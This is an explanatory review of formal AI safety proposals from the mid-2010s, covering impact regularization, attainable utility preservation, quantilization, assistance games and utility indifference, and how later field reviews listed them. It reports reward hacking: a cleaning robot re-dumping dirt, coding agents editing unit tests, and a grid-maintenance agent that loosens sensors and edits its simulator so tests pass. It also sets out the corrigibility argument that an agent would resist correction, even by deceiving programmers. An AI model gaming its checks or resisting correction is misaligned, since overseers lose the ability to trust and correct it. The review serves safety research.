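# What became of the formal AI safety proposals of the mid-2010s: impact measures, quantilizers, assistance games and utility indifference

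## The problem the five proposals were meant to solve

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm that nobody intended. In the mid-2010s a small number of researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, treated part of this as a mathematical problem. They assumed a machine that pursues its goal very capably but whose designers got the goal somewhat wrong, and looked for formulas that would keep the machine safe anyway. Five of the resulting proposals are impact regularization, attainable utility preservation, quantilization, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and utility indifference. All five start from, or react against, the idea of an agent that always takes the action expected to yield the most of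 some numerical quantity.

### Agents that maximize reward

This picture is usually formalized in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) sets it out as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

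The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the state that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E stands for the average over what might happen. An agent that knows its Q-values needs no further plan. In each state it takes the action with the highest one.

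*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for the action that delivers the box and 0 for every other action, and that γ is 0.9. Delivery takes three actions if the robot goes straight through the vase, so the first step on that route has a Q-value of 0.9², or 0.81. Going around the vase takes five actions, so the first step on that route has a Q-value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The robot takes the shorter route because it scores higher, and breaks the vase. This is not a malfunction, because the reward function contains no term for the vase.

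If the designers subtract 1 for breaking the vase, which happens on the second action, the straight route is worth 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 and the robot takes the detour. But this penalty protects only the vase. The robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers could identify and penalize every possible disruption.

Several of the proposals use a utility function, which scores whole outcomes or histories, instead of a reward function, which scores single steps. The agent then maximizes expected utility. The problem with the vase is the same in both cases.

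### When the reward is slightly wrong

Reward misspecification means that the reward or goal given to an agent differs from what its designers want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, makes this difference measurable by using two scores. In one environment, the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal square. A separate performance score subtracts 5 if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can retrieve it.

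Other examples are harmless. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. Turner and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that died on purpose to avoid a level where points were harder to get, and another that volleyed a Pong ball endlessly because a learned reward predictor gave this a high score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most recorded cases of this kind are benign.

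An error in an agent's goal matters more as the agent becomes more skilled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the general argument in 2014, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of an omitted variable for a tiny gain in one the objective includes. The vase was an omitted variable. A weak optimizer does limited damage because it finds few such trades. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a video game that contains a glitch worth more points than honest play. A learner too weak to find the glitch keeps playing the game, while a stronger one abandons the game to exploit the glitch.

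This is an instance of Goodhart's law, and safety researchers have made a verb of it. Goodharting means pushing so hard on an imperfect measure that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. In the mid-2010s the case for it rested mostly on examples and informal argument. Formal results came later:

- Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that cover only some of the attributes a person cares about, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions under which endless optimization of such a reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.
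- Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized imperfect rewards across a wide range of environments and often found a critical point beyond which more optimization lowered true performance.
- *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small the error can be. In its main example the real goal carries a large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. A proxy that attaches even a slight reward to the stepping stone on the way can make it more profitable, on average, to stay on the stepping stone.

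Marklund and colleagues go furthest, asking how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry for a fully informed maximizer of that proxy to stay above a chosen safety threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, has the form D / p. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the bound is enormous. They estimate that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe specification would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, so that the agent has fallbacks when some prove unattainable.

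Their example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random in the same role would be unlikely to get a code change accepted. The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, or at best only about others in the same known group. This is a strong assumption, since human preferences are more regular than that and reward models do generalize to some extent. The theorem is therefore better read as a bound for a hard case than as a forecast about any existing system.

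### Why the agent was a maximizer, and why its goal was assumed wrong

In 2014 nobody had an advanced AI to examine, so theorists used existing idealized models. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work on quantilizers, calls expected utility maximizers a common model for idealized agents, one that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's preliminary measure of machine intelligence, which is how much reward an agent can collect across arbitrary environments. The measure is based on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent for solving that task. Soares and Fallenstein thought the measure was inadequate because a high-scoring agent would probably seize control of its own observations instead of doing what the reward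 was meant to encourage. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already called an AI that implements a utility function "the most likely situation".

Engineering, like decision theory, seemed to make reward maximizers a natural thing to study. Reinforcement learning contributed to some of the celebrated results of those years, including programs that learned Atari games from the score and a program that beat a champion at Go. Amodei and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, preferred to discuss practical accidents and thought that talk of superintelligence invited needless speculation. They still expected trouble from the growing promise of reinforcement learning, from more complex environments and from systems that act without a person approving each step.

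Taylor and colleagues distinguish value specification, the attempt to give a system the right goal, from error tolerance, the attempt to design systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the goal is wrong. Interest in error tolerance came partly from pessimism about listing everything a system must not do. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observe that an AI could satisfy the instruction "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, and "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. One can add "and don't kill anyone", but a more powerful system has more ways to do harm, so the list has to grow with its power.

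Engineers are used to fixing such faults after they appear. That fails if the first mistake is irreversible. As Turner and colleagues remark, correcting a factory robot's reward function doesn't help once the robot has smashed expensive equipment. Correction may also fail because the agent resists it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, U*. The agent still evaluates its options by U, and the change scores badly by that measure because the agent would then stop pursuing U. By default, it therefore has an incentive to prevent the correction, if necessary by deceiving the programmers, even though it knows what they meant. A corrigible agent is instead willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

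Taylor and colleagues consider a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. By that strict standard, good behavior in today's weak systems is poor evidence that a safeguard is adequate, which is one reason so much of the work took the form of definitions and theorems.

### Where each proposal intervenes

Two of the proposals penalize the agent for the changes it causes. Impact regularization, which Armstrong and Levinstein developed and Amodei and colleagues sketched in a related form, adds a penalty to the agent's objective for how much its actions alter the world. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (AUP), the latest of the five, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

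Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, limits how hard an agent optimizes. Instead of taking the single best action, the agent picks at random from the best fraction of actions in a trusted distribution, such as actions a person might take. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) concerns what the agent believes about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues frame it as a game in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues examined further, concerns shutdown. It adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent neither gains nor loses if people switch it off.

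### How developers train language models

The most widely used AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are trained by a process that these proposals were not designed for. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust a neural network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. The network is thus trained to imitate the text. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this kind of objective, which evaluates an agent's actions directly, from a "consequentialist" objective, which evaluates the outcomes.

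Next comes learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer a person would choose, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect measure, so it can be Goodharted. To limit this, developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behavior departs, on average, from that of a reference model, typically the model from before this stage. They may also stop the training early. A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can check, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests. Many of these tasks now involve long sequences of actions. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and release the model.

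The agent imagined in the mid-2010s proposals consults its reward function at every decision. A released language model does not, because rewards acted on it only during training, alongside a great deal of imitation. A formula meant to govern an agent's choices must therefore be applied through the training process or the software around the model, and a proof about an exact maximizer does not automatically carry over. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen systems might still behave as if they were optimizing some outcome. They also point to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to score better on benchmarks, which shows that misspecified rewards did not disappear with the change of method.

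### Abandoned, absorbed, unresolved

A proposal counts as abandoned if work on the method has stopped. It counts as absorbed if the method, its guarantee or its aim continues in other work, even under another name. It counts as unresolved if the original problem still has no accepted solution. A proposal can fit more than one category, for example if researchers dropped the method and the problem remains open.

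They can also apply to different parts of the same proposal. Each of the five has a method (a formula or procedure), a formal result (a theorem or similar result that holds under stated assumptions), and an aim (the behavior its inventors hoped to secure). Suppose engineers adopt a penalty term because it makes training more stable, but in doing so break an assumption of its safety theorem. They have absorbed the method but not the theorem, and only the resulting system's behavior can show whether they have served the aim. A later technique can also pursue the same aim without any of the original mathematics. Each proposal therefore needs separate verdicts on its method, formal result and aim. Resemblance is weak evidence of absorption. Showing that a proposal was absorbed requires a shared formula, a traceable line of descent, or a theorem whose assumptions still hold in the new setting.

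## How reviews of the field listed the five proposals, 2016 to 2026

Researchers have reviewed AI safety often enough since 2016 that we can trace the five proposals from one review to the next. The reviews show fairly well when attention to a proposal changed. A proposal's absence from a review is weaker evidence that work on it stopped, because the reviewer may have renamed it, put it under another heading or overlooked it.

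### Agendas and surveys before the annual lists

Both research agendas of 2016 gave several of the proposals a prominent place. Amodei and colleagues chose five problems. The first was avoiding negative side effects, and the first remedy they discussed for it was an impact regularizer. In the same discussion they mentioned CIRL as one way to make an agent take other people's interests into account. They mentioned shutdown only in passing. Taylor and colleagues chose eight topics, including impact measures and mild optimization. Another topic, averting instrumental incentives (reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal), covered shutdown and utility indifference. CIRL had no topic of its own, and AUP did not yet exist.

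Two years later Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter published *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which groups ideas by the problem they address. It lists indifference and CIRL as alternative approaches to corrigibility, though their mathematics is quite different. CIRL is included because an agent that is unsure of its reward has a reason to accept correction.

Larks, a pseudonymous author, wrote yearly reviews from 2016 to 2021 to advise donors. They are mostly arranged by organization and are more useful for tracking who was working than which proposals survived. Rohin Shah's review of 2018 and 2019 covered impact regularization near its height and reported a good deal of progress in 2018 on specific measures, including AUP.

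By 2022 the headings had changed. Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on side effects herself, divided the field in *Paradigms of AI Alignment* into outer alignment (rewarding the right behavior), inner alignment (getting a system to learn the goal that the reward expresses) and supporting research such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. None of the five proposals had its own heading. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, first appeared in 2023 and still has a subsection on CIRL, under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. The survey groups CIRL with methods that extend human feedback and treats it as one of several ways to supply better feedback, whereas in 2016 it had been an alternative to giving an agent a fixed reward.

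### The graveyard of 2023

The closest record of the later years is a series of annual lists called shallow reviews. The first came out in 2023, followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Each entry describes a research agenda in a sentence or two and explains how it is supposed to help. Most also name some researchers and list the year's papers and posts, and many estimate how many people work on the agenda full time.

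An appendix to the 2023 edition, titled "Graveyard", lists about twenty ideas. One item reads only "Quantilizers". Another is "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", Stuart Russell's name for the program built around assistance games, with a pointer to two projects that aim to make AI safe through formal verification. A third groups impact measures, conservative agency and side effects, with an arrow to "power aversion". *Conservative Agency* is the AUP paper, so this item covers two of the five proposals. Utility indifference is not on the list.

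All three items were related to work that the same document listed as active. Mild optimization, the family that includes quantilizers, kept a regular entry with an estimate of two full-time researchers, followed by a question mark. Reward learning also kept a regular entry, which described people at Russell's center in Berkeley as still trying to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems". Nearly the same phrase appeared among the inactive items.

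The arrow to power aversion is harder to interpret. It points to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, which aimed to give models incentives not to gain more power than they need. The reviewers wrote that they did not know the current state of that research. Impact measures and power aversion also penalize different things, since the robot that breaks the vase gains no power by doing so. The arrow suits AUP better, but it is a poor guide to what became of work on the original problem of side effects. Elsewhere in its appendices, the same edition lists Sheila McIlrath's work on side effects without calling it inactive.

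The graveyard mixes ideas that people had dropped with names that people had stopped using. It includes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with a note that it now went by other names. Two years later, Arb Research had an active entry for debate with six outputs. "Oracle AI", the old idea of a system that only answers questions, was according to its note not so much dead as a description of nearly everything done with language models. Several other items have question marks. The entry for quantilizers is only the word "Quantilizers", so readers can't tell whether the idea or just the name had been dropped.

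Research agendas also turned over across the whole field. The 2023 edition's main author remarked that the active ones had changed completely in five years, unless one described them very vaguely. So the disappearance of the five proposals' names is not evidence that they had failed worse than their contemporaries.

In 2024 the reviewers used the "graveyard" heading mostly for institutions and teams, including the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's agent foundations group. They started from the previous year's list, moved agendas without public output to a separate place, and added new ones. An idea in the 2023 graveyard would not automatically return to the list, so its absence from the next graveyard doesn't show that it was revived.

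### The growth of mild optimization

The description of mild optimization hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. According to it, Goodharting leads to disaster if designers fail to specify a superintelligent agent's preferences exactly. They should therefore make the agent satisfice, or accept a good-enough outcome, so that humanity keeps some share of the future. The description fits quantilizers only loosely, since they leave the utility function unchanged.

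The contents of the entry changed almost entirely between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 entry included work on "soft optimization" by Jeremy Gillen. The 2024 entry names Jobst Heitzig, Simon Fischer and Jessica Taylor, and gives the headcount as a question mark. Taylor's quantilizers had entered the graveyard a year earlier. Two of the three outputs listed in 2024 concern agents that aim to meet an aspiration instead of maximizing, and the third is titled *How to safely use an optimizer*.

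In 2025 the estimate rose to 10 to 50 full-time researchers, at least five times the 2023 figure, with Google DeepMind as the funder. Yet Arb Research lists only four outputs. One is MONA, a DeepMind method that trains an agent to look only one step ahead while an overseer judges the longer-term merit of each step. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote the other three, which concern homeostatic goals, where too much is as bad as too little, and tests of whether AI systems respect them. None of the three people named in 2024 wrote or co-wrote any of the four.

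Most of the apparent growth therefore looks like relabeling. MONA appears in two other places in the same edition, among DeepMind's outputs and under methods that use existing models to align further ones. The 2023 edition mentions "myopic training", the broad idea behind MONA, in its introduction as one of a dozen techniques in general use, but does not connect it with mild optimization. Without MONA, the 2025 entry would have consisted of work by Pihlakas and a few co-authors, which could hardly support an estimate of ten people. The estimate may count DeepMind staff whose work produced no listed paper, but the entry names no such staff.

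Two researchers whose earlier work was listed under mild optimization had meanwhile moved to another heading. Arb Research files Heitzig's 2025 paper with "soft maximization" in its title under corrigibility, along with Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. A reader who followed only the mild optimization heading would see new researchers but miss that these two had continued. The problem that mild optimization is meant to address also changed, from goals that generalize badly to new situations in the 2024 edition to the difficulty of specifying values in the 2025 edition.

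### Assistance games and shutdown

Assistance games have kept an entry throughout, though its scope changed every year. The entry was called reward learning in 2023, "Assistance games / reward learning" in 2024 and "Assistance games, assistive agents" in 2025. The reviewers estimated ten or more full-time researchers in 2024 and gave no figure in the other two years.

Judging by their titles, the five outputs in the 2024 edition cover learned reward functions, proxies, preferences that an AI can influence, and the internals of preference models, and none is about an assistance game. Two of them, *Correlated Proxies* and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study penalties that keep an agent close to a trusted policy, an approach more like quantilization than CIRL.

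The 2025 list also has five outputs, but more of them are about assistance games proper. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant by solving these games at a larger scale than before, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* also works with the formal game. Another paper on the list, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, seems from its title to keep CIRL's aim of assisting people but drop the step of inferring their rewards. Arb Research moved one of the 2024 papers on learned rewards to a separate entry for the safety of reinforcement learning.

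The 2023 and 2024 editions both describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an "industrialised" form of this research. If that were right, CIRL would have been absorbed into the standard way of training language models. The reviewers give no argument for the description, and they apply it to reward learning in general, a field older and wider than CIRL. It shows how knowledgeable observers saw the relationship, but it doesn't establish that CIRL and RLHF share a formula or that RLHF descended from CIRL.

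Utility indifference is the hardest of the five to follow because the reviewers gave it no entry of its own and listed the problem it addresses under corrigibility. In 2023 they estimated that three researchers were working on the main corrigibility entry, and they listed no output. They praised an online discussion of corrigibility, complained that none of the participants was working on the subject, and pointed to a "neglected result" by Koen Holtman. In the 2024 edition they estimated 1 to 10 researchers and listed three outputs. Two of these have the shutdown problem in their titles, and one of those two proposes solving it with incomplete preferences rather than Armstrong's adjustment of utilities.

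In 2025 Arb Research split corrigibility into two parts and estimated that 1 to 10 researchers worked on each. The more theoretical part has ten outputs, including work by Elliott Thornley on agents that can be shut down and a paper on an off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. The other part has nine, but three of these are about cryptography and hidden backdoors in neural networks and have little obvious connection with shutdown. Experiments on whether language models resist being switched off appear under other headings, as tests of existing systems. Interest in the problem grew between 2023 and 2025, but the titles do not suggest that interest in utility indifference also grew.

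The table sets the two agendas of 2016 beside the three annual lists. Numbers of researchers are the reviewers' own estimates.

| Review | Impact measures, including AUP | Quantilization | Assistance games | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Main remedy for side effects | No section | One remedy for side effects | Shutdown mentioned in passing |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Own topic | Part of mild optimization | No topic of its own | Part of a topic on incentives |
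| 2023 edition | Graveyard, with an arrow to power aversion | Graveyard; mild optimization live, about 2 researchers | "Provably beneficial" AI in graveyard; reward learning live | No entry; corrigibility live, 3 researchers |
| 2024 edition | No entry | Mild optimization live, 3 outputs | Live, 10 or more researchers, 5 outputs | No entry; corrigibility live, 1–10 researchers, 3 outputs |
| Arb Research, 2025 | No entry under goal robustness or corrigibility | Mild optimization live, 10–50 researchers, 4 outputs | Live, 5 outputs | No entry under corrigibility, which has two live parts, 1–10 researchers each, 19 outputs |

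Impact measures declined most clearly. They were central to both 2016 agendas but had no entry in 2024. Some related work remained. Arb Research lists a paper on incentives for "responsiveness, instrumental control and impact" under AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. It also lists a paper on learning safely when some actions are irreversible, under reinforcement learning. Preventing irreversible damage was one of the original reasons for wanting an impact measure.

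### Laboratory and government documents

Laboratories also publish plans, which show what a developer intends to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system itself acts against its developers' intentions. Against misuse, it proposes identifying dangerous capabilities early, then combining security, restricted access, monitoring and safeguards built into the model. It ends by sketching how such measures could support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

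The list of contributors is more closely connected to the five proposals than this outline is. It includes Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, and Krakovna and Everitt, who had both reviewed the field earlier. People who worked on the formal proposals went on to help write a leading developer's safety plan, and they may have brought the same concerns. Their involvement does not show that the plan uses any of their formulas, because researchers can change methods when they change projects.

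Arb Research names this document as DeepMind's public alignment agenda and records that OpenAI had none. The other reviews it points to include two international ones, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities and the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus, first issued in 2025, sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in 2026, covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways of managing those risks. These categories are so broad that any of the five proposals could fit in them, so the headings alone don't show whether any survived. Similarly, a mention of corrigibility in such a document would be evidence of concern about shutdown, but not that utility indifference was an accepted answer.

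### Counting researchers and papers

The headcounts in the annual lists are rough guesses. The reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover, and they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Many of the ranges are wide enough to hide a large change. In 2025 the same estimate of 10 to 50 researchers is given for mild optimization, which has four outputs, and for the removal of dangerous knowledge from trained models, which has 18. The theoretical part of corrigibility has ten outputs and at most ten researchers. Either productivity differs greatly between these groups, or the estimates measure something other than the number of people who wrote the listed papers.

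Counts of outputs are more reliable, if one allows for the effort that went into the search. The lists contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become only 360, so most of the 2025 increase must have come from a more thorough search, as the reviewers partly acknowledge.

Mild optimization's share of the links fell from about 1% in 2024 to 0.5% in 2025, even as its estimated headcount became one of the larger ones. Assistance games fell from about 1.7% to 0.6%, while theoretical work on corrigibility stayed roughly level, at 1% and then about 1.3%. These shares are so small that filing a single paper differently would change them noticeably, but they make it unlikely that work on quantilization boomed in 2025. For comparison, Arb Research lists 44 outputs that year for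 sparse coding, one technique within interpretability.

The choice of papers has its own biases. In 2023 the reviewers included an agenda if the review's main author had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. They described their criterion for the 2024 edition as "vibes". For 2025 they searched more systematically, starting with papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract and with the work of about 120 known safety researchers. Such a search could easily miss the work of an engineer who used an impact penalty in a warehouse robot and described it in the vocabulary of robotics. This matters particularly for judging whether a proposal was absorbed into ordinary engineering, because an absorbed method may no longer be labelled as safety research.

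The reviewers also asked experts for comments and literature, and they thank Pihlakas and David Lindner, who co-wrote MONA, among many others. Which works appear in a four-item entry may therefore depend partly on who replied. Language models helped to filter and sort the links before people checked them by hand, but some errors got through. A reader of the 2025 edition pointed out that three titles in an entry on the company AE Studio did not exist, although their links led to real work. The list now has the correct titles.

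Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". For example, the previous year's edition, for 2024, at first had no entry for Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might guide the design of AI and who had been listed in 2023. The reviewers restored the entry after he commented that he was still working and had just published a summary of his year's research. They had overlooked an agenda with one full-time researcher, and by their own estimates several of the five proposals had little more support than that.

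## Impact regularization: penalizing side effects

Impact regularization leaves the designers' reward as it is and subtracts a charge for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for one step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the ordinary task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the agent's action, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state against which the designers measure impact. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β sets how much each unit of impact reduces the agent's total reward.

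A penalty is more flexible than a prohibition. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, because it couldn't break the eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The formula is attractive because it doesn't have to mention eggs or vases. But designers still have to choose a baseline and a deviation measure, and much of the research examined what goes wrong with each choice.

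### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful AI in mind. They write its utility as U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ is the weight given to R. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and R to have no limit. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain on its task.

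Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. The AI can assign probabilities to such a world only if that world had some chance of occurring, so they suggest sending the starting signal along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If X is the signal arriving and ¬X is the signal failing to arrive, the AI has a low impact when the world it predicts given X is close to the world it predicts given ¬X.

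At the level of atoms the two worlds always differ, whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same. If V_w is the list of values in world w, one possible penalty is

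R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

the largest gap between the two probabilities for any single list of values. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing many of the items. As it stands the formula is weak. It can't exceed 1, although they wanted R to have no limit. And billions of variables allow so many different lists that each has a minute probability, so the largest gap could stay minute even if the AI moved the world to entirely different lists. The formula would mainly catch an AI that made one particular outcome likely. Armstrong and Levinstein offer it as one option and mention that softer versions might work.

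Another of their ideas is to equate low impact with being hard to detect. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace presumably had very little impact. Similarly, the AI could estimate how much information about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. The more information the observer would need, the lower the impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein want to count only effects that one could predict in advance. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly for that reason the voter chooses the candidate who then wins a very close election. They do not want to call this a high impact, since any trifle could have swung such an election.

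An AI with a low enough impact may also be useless. The designers could start with the penalty weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no safe range at all, because the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the later development of AI, and the AI might foresee this.

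"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes ways to permit particular large effects. In one example, people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. They ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. The designers make Alice care only about worlds in which Bob is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact, and Alice gives it. Bob is designed the same way with respect to Alice, so he gives his coordinate too. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

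This fails for robots that can move around and notice each other. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised another difficulty in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe program that only solves mathematical problems is enough. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate might be one that affects the world in an unintended way. An early reference article, *Low impact*, describes Armstrong's suggestions as "mostly shot down", but still counts them as progress over having none.

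### Relative reachability

Krakovna's group at DeepMind turned to worlds small enough to define everything exactly and run the agent. They start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum runs over all its policies, and γ_r is a discount factor no greater than 1. If y is three steps away and γ_r is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent can never get to y, it is 0. With γ_r equal to 1, distance doesn't matter and reachability is simply the best available chance of ever arriving.

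The most obvious deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s to the baseline s′. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has to break an egg would receive no additional penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

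The sum runs over every state y in the set S of possible states. Each term is the amount by which y is less reachable from the actual state than from the baseline, or zero otherwise. Dividing the sum by the number of states gives the average loss of reachability.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten squares in a room with one vase. The room has 20 possible states, ten with the vase whole and ten with it broken. The robot can reach all 20 from the baseline, which is the untouched room, but only ten after breaking the vase. With γ_r set to 1, the penalty is therefore 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one leaves 20 within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves ten, for a penalty of 0.75.

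Breaking the second vase therefore adds to the penalty, but less than breaking the first. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k, so a robot that breaks a hundred is penalized hardly more than one that breaks ten. This happens because every state has the same weight, whether or not anybody cares about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would let human preferences back into the measure. Attainable utility preservation generalizes the formula by replacing the states with a set of other goals.

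### Sushi, vases and the choice of baseline

The starting state works as a baseline for measuring an agent's impact as long as the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise with a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference although it did nothing to the sushi. It therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

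The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the customer eats the sushi too, so the agent incurs no penalty and leaves the dish alone. In another example, a vase is moving toward the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a vase that is safe on the floor counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. The agent therefore collects the reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

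The stepwise inaction baseline, a variant of one that Turner and colleagues used, is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in the latest step. The agent incurs only one penalty for rescuing the vase, in the step in which it earns the reward. From then on the baseline also contains a rescued vase, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty.

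So short a comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent simulate two futures in which it does nothing more, called inaction rollouts, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline. They compare the two futures at every later step, giving less weight to later steps.

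Doing nothing isn't always a sensible default, however. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. If the penalty is measured against that crash, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

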